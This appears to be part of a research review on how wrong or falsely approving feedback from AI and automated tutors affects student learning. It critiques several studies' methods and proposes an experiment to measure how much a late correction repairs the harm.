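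### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups. Everyone worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received LLM-written feedback with errors in none, half and all of the messages, respectively, and the fourth received no feedback.

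Learners whose feedback was always right and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than those who got none. The always-wrong group also spent longer on the tasks and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Learners thought the feedback was less accurate when it contained more errors. Those who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback.

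Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought harder as a result. The accuracy ratings and the extra time fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people who spend longer on a problem may learn more whatever their reason for doing so. Adding a group that received correct feedback and had to spend the same extra time on it would help to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the time.

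The pre-test and post-test used the same two questions for each lesson. Seeing a question twice can raise scores, but the group without feedback also saw them twice, so this can't easily explain the difference between groups. The greater problem is that repeating the questions tests only whether learners can solve them the second time. It might not reveal a false rule that would cause mistakes on a new problem, and it can't show whether any effect lasted.

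The group with errors in half of its feedback did not significantly outperform the group with no feedback. But a significant result in another group and a non-significant result in this one don't show that the two groups differ. If the four groups were the same size, each had 63 learners, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the groups do differ, perhaps people who find one error after another learn to check everything, while those who find errors only half the time don't know which messages to trust. The experiment also didn't test error rates far below half, which a usable tutor would have.

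The published abstract also contains two opposite results for how useful learners found the feedback. In one sentence, they found the always-wrong feedback more useful than the other two kinds, but in a later one, they found feedback less useful as errors increased. The second result better fits the conclusion that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what they learned, so the first is probably a mistake.

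A second experiment, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models* by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, supports a similar conclusion. Learners who saw LLM explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers improved more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw a correct explanation. A flawed explanation can evidently still teach something if most of its reasoning is sound.

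### When the tutor approves a mistake

Approving a student's mistake seems to be much more harmful. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied introductory programming students who described in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. An automatic grader marked each description right or wrong, then always showed model answers. The grader was a simple statistical model, not an LLM, and was about 87% accurate.

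To produce more grading errors, the researchers had the system always mark two of the practice questions right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Participants then answered slightly altered versions of the questions without feedback. For example, a "<" in the code might become a ">". After exclusions, 29 students explained their thinking in interviews, and 36 did a similar exercise alone in an online survey. The table shows the estimated chance of getting the altered question right.

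| Practice answer and verdict | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong answer, marked right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right answer, marked wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

In the survey, false approval more than halved students' chance of success on the later question, even though the model answers were on the screen. Students often skipped the model answers after a good mark, and some who read them decided that their own answer was similar enough. Interviewees recognised their wrong answers an estimated 73% of the time when the grader marked them wrong, but 37% of the time when it marked them right. In the survey, the figures were 75% and 20%. When students failed the later question after a false approval, 60% of their answers repeated the original mistake or contained more errors.

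This helps reconcile the study with the previous two. An explanation that contradicts what a learner knows gives her a reason to look for the error, but approval implies that there is none. An LLM tutor that approves a mistake may also end the discussion without showing a model answer, which would make her even less likely to notice the mistake.

False rejection had a less consistent effect. It significantly reduced later success in the survey but not in the interviews, perhaps because explaining their thinking made interviewees engage more with the feedback. In 22 of the 23 cases where a student failed the later question after a false rejection, their answer still showed that they understood the code. Students had often reworded a good description until it was too vague to earn the mark.

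These estimates can show why testers shouldn't simply add the two kinds of error together. In the strong class from the detection section, a tutor judges 1,000 answers, approving 10 of the 100 wrong ones and flagging 90 of the 900 right ones. At the survey's rates, the 10 false approvals would lead to about 2 fewer correct answers later, and the 90 false rejections to about 28 fewer. At the interviews' rates, the losses would be about 1 and 5. A false approval may do more lasting damage to a student's understanding, but in a class that gets most answers right, false rejections can still lose students more marks because there are many more of them.

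The estimates are uncertain because the experiment wasn't fully randomised. Li, Hsu and colleagues couldn't assign students to write a wrong answer, so they adjusted statistically for differences such as the question and the student's confidence. If the same two questions were marked right for everyone, as seems likely, most of the false approvals came from those questions and most of the correct rejections from others. That would make it hard to separate the effect of the verdict from the difficulty of the question. The interviews offer some reassurance, since what students did and said shows the same process.

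### Errors that students don't notice

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* distinguishes obvious slips from misleading explanations, which can do harm without being noticed. In this study, 70 students took a statistics mock exam and received 2,389 feedback messages from GPT-4, which had the correct answers. The researchers found errors in 167 of the messages (7%), or about 2.4 per student.

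The 7% figure includes anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner, so some of the faults counted are minor. It may also miss some serious ones, because one researcher read all the messages and a second checked only those the first had flagged. The study didn't measure what students learned, so the figure can't show how much harm the errors did. To estimate that, testers would need to know how many students noticed each kind of error.

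Most students didn't notice a chatbot's errors in a study of science and engineering topics. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, let participants check the chatbot's answers against reading materials and the internet. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even with an incentive to do so, according to Stevens News, the news service of the lead author's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

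That gap is partly due to people copying wrong answers during practice, which doesn't necessarily mean they learned something false. But the researchers also found that undetected errors harmed learning and made participants less confident in their abilities. The contrast with Steinbach's always-wrong group suggests that learners benefit from errors only when they catch them.

### Can a warning help?

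If unnoticed errors do the most damage, warning students that the tutor makes mistakes might reduce the harm. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a warning in autumn 2025 with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The students practised systems of equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox, whose hints came from hand-written rules and contained no errors.

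One group saw a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and an instruction to think critically about his guidance. The other group saw an instruction to read his guidance carefully. Students who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = .02). The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step.

The warning therefore changed students' behaviour even though the tutor was always right. Since there were no errors to find, this doesn't show that students became better at judging feedback. The extra hints came from Maddox, so students weren't checking his advice against another source. They may have felt less sure of themselves and wanted more help. Many students missed the post-test because classes were cancelled, and the researchers reported no learning results.

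A later experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, did include wrong answers. Learners adopted fewer of them when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic. If a chatbot sounds unsure of everything, students can't tell from its wording which answers are wrong, and they may stop using its good answers too. Anyone testing a warning should therefore measure how often students reject correct feedback as well as how often they catch mistakes.

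### What a supervised trial says about an unsupervised tutor

Another safeguard is to have a person check every message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Students who answered a multiple-choice question wrongly could get a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, the AI model LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it.

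The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But they found these by having tutors review only the 926 drafts that had been edited or replaced. The other 2,691 went to students unchanged, and as the trial's methods are described, nobody checked them for errors that the supervising tutor had missed. If 1% of them contained an error, there would be 27 more errors, and the overall rate would be 0.9%.

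People can be too trusting when they check an AI's work. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed student work that already had a score. When the score was unfairly harsh, the resulting gap in grading fairness was 22% larger if the score was labeled as coming from an AI instead of another teacher. For overly generous scores, which are closer to approving a student's mistake, the label made no significant difference. The tutors in the LearnLM trial took responsibility for every message and changed a quarter of the drafts, but their approval still isn't an independent check.

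Without supervision, students would have received about a quarter of the messages in a form that an expert wanted to change. Most of those changes probably had little to do with accuracy. The most common reason for an edit was to adjust the pace (44.3%), often because the student was losing patience with LearnLM's questions. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone.

The low count of factual errors is harder to apply to an unsupervised tutor. Each draft continued a conversation that a human tutor had kept on course, whereas a tutor working alone could build on its own earlier mistake. LearnLM also received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so it started with much of the error detection and diagnosis already done.

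The trial also does not show that LearnLM made fewer errors than people do. The main text gives no count of errors in messages that the human tutors wrote themselves. For a fair comparison, independent experts would read a random sample of messages from each source, including approved drafts, without knowing who wrote them.

Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger follow-up with 1,525 students in 10 schools, whose results are due in summer 2026. The registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), improves on the first trial by keeping each student in one group throughout and using an independent standardised test. It has two AI groups, which differ in how much information about the student the model receives. A person checks every message in both groups, so the trial can't show how unchecked messages affect learning.

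### Correct in the session, wrong on the test

Researchers often treat a corrected answer as a sign that the student has learned. The LearnLM trial recorded whether students got the same question right after receiving help and whether they got the first question of the next topic right.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question again | First question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
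| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students with a human tutor were 26 percentage points ahead of those given a hint on the repeated question, but only 4.5 points ahead on the next topic. With LearnLM, the lead shrank from 28 points to 10. A tester who looked only at the repeated question would greatly overestimate either tutor's effect. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

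The fencing experiment of November 2026 shows a similar gap. The tutored learners corrected most of their errors in the session but had only a modest advantage on the test a few minutes later. Among the tutored learners, Asher and colleagues found that each error resolved with the tutor's help was associated with a score 0.41 standard deviations higher on the practised skills, and each problem solved at the first attempt with a score 0.70 standard deviations higher. Resolving errors may have helped, but stronger learners were probably also more likely to resolve them, so this comparison can't show how much it helped.

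Learners' opinions can't replace a test either. In the same experiment, people who received an explanation rated their feedback more effective than people who saw only the correct answer did, but they didn't learn reliably more. The tutored learners spent about 13 minutes practising, compared with about 7 in the other groups, so the extra time may partly explain their advantage.

Asher and colleagues have published all the chat transcripts. Another team could mark the errors in the tutor's messages and check whether learners who received wrong messages did worse on the matching test question. The tutor had the correct equations, so it may have made few errors, and weaker learners may have received more of them because their own messages were more confusing. Still, this would be an easy way to look for harm before running a new experiment.

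### When grades change for other reasons

A tutor can also affect learning without saying anything wrong. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US university. Some instructors' classes could use a GPT-4o tutor that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the classes with the tutor.

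Students in those classes also took part less in online course activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes. Participation fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the number of days students used the course site fell by 0.51 standard deviations. In classes with the tutor, students who used it were more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. This could happen even if all its answers were correct.

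The researchers randomised only 30 instructors, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would be if they had randomised the students individually. If instructors marked their own students' work, differences in marking could also have affected the grades. If participation counted towards the grade, lower participation would also have reduced grades directly.

Comparing classes with and without a tutor can't isolate the harm from wrong feedback, because grades could fall even if the tutor is accurate, or rise even if its errors do harm. To isolate that harm, researchers have to give everyone the same tutor and vary only whether its feedback is right.

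### How to test a late correction

The same approach could test how much a correction helps if it arrives late, which none of these studies examined. The repair rate counts a fixed message as a full success whether the student sees the correction ten seconds or a week later. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people learned nothing from inaccurate feedback and didn't start learning straight away once it became accurate. This suggests that a late correction may not undo all the harm.

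Researchers could test this with equations such as 3(x − 4) = 18, where a program can immediately recognise the mistake 3x − 4 = 18. The first time a student makes this mistake, the program would randomly assign her to one of four groups. She has already written the wrong answer by then, so researchers don't have to make her write one, which was the obstacle in the autograder study.

| Group | When she makes the mistake | At the start of the next lesson |
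|---|---|---|
| Right feedback | The tutor points to the bracket | It explains brackets again |
| Quick correction | It approves her line, then withdraws this before the next problem and explains brackets | It explains brackets again |
| Late correction | It approves her line | It withdraws its approval and explains brackets |
| No correction | It approves her line | It explains another topic |

A week after the second lesson, all the students would solve new equations such as 5(x − 2) = 20 without the tutor. After this test, the researchers would correct the last group's mistake. The first two groups need the second explanation because the late-correction group would otherwise have seen the right method more recently, and might do better for that reason alone.

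The difference between quick and late correction is the cost of the delay. The share of the damage that a late correction repairs is

recovery = (late correction − no correction) / (right feedback − no correction)

where each term is the group's share of correct answers on the final test. If 60% are correct after right feedback, 40% after no correction and 52% after a late correction, the correction has recovered 12 of the 20 points lost, or 60%.

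Such a study would have to be large. If each student answers one test question, reliably telling 52% from 60% takes about 600 students in each group. If only one student in five makes the mistake, the researchers would have to recruit about 12,000 students. Using several test questions and several common mistakes would reduce this number considerably.

The program should also record how often each student used the faulty method before the correction, whether she had already noticed the error, and whether she read the correction at all. It should then record how she responds the next time the tutor correctly points out a mistake, because a student who has just learned that the tutor gave her wrong feedback may ignore it when it is right.

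Deliberately marking children's mistakes as correct raises an ethical problem. The ethics board for the autograder study allowed false marks because students already met such errors in their course, the exercise carried no credit and the researchers corrected the errors afterwards. A school that found this unacceptable could wait for its tutor to make real mistakes and randomise only whether students hear about them later that day or at the start of the next lesson. This would show whether the delay made the harm worse, but not how much harm the original error did.
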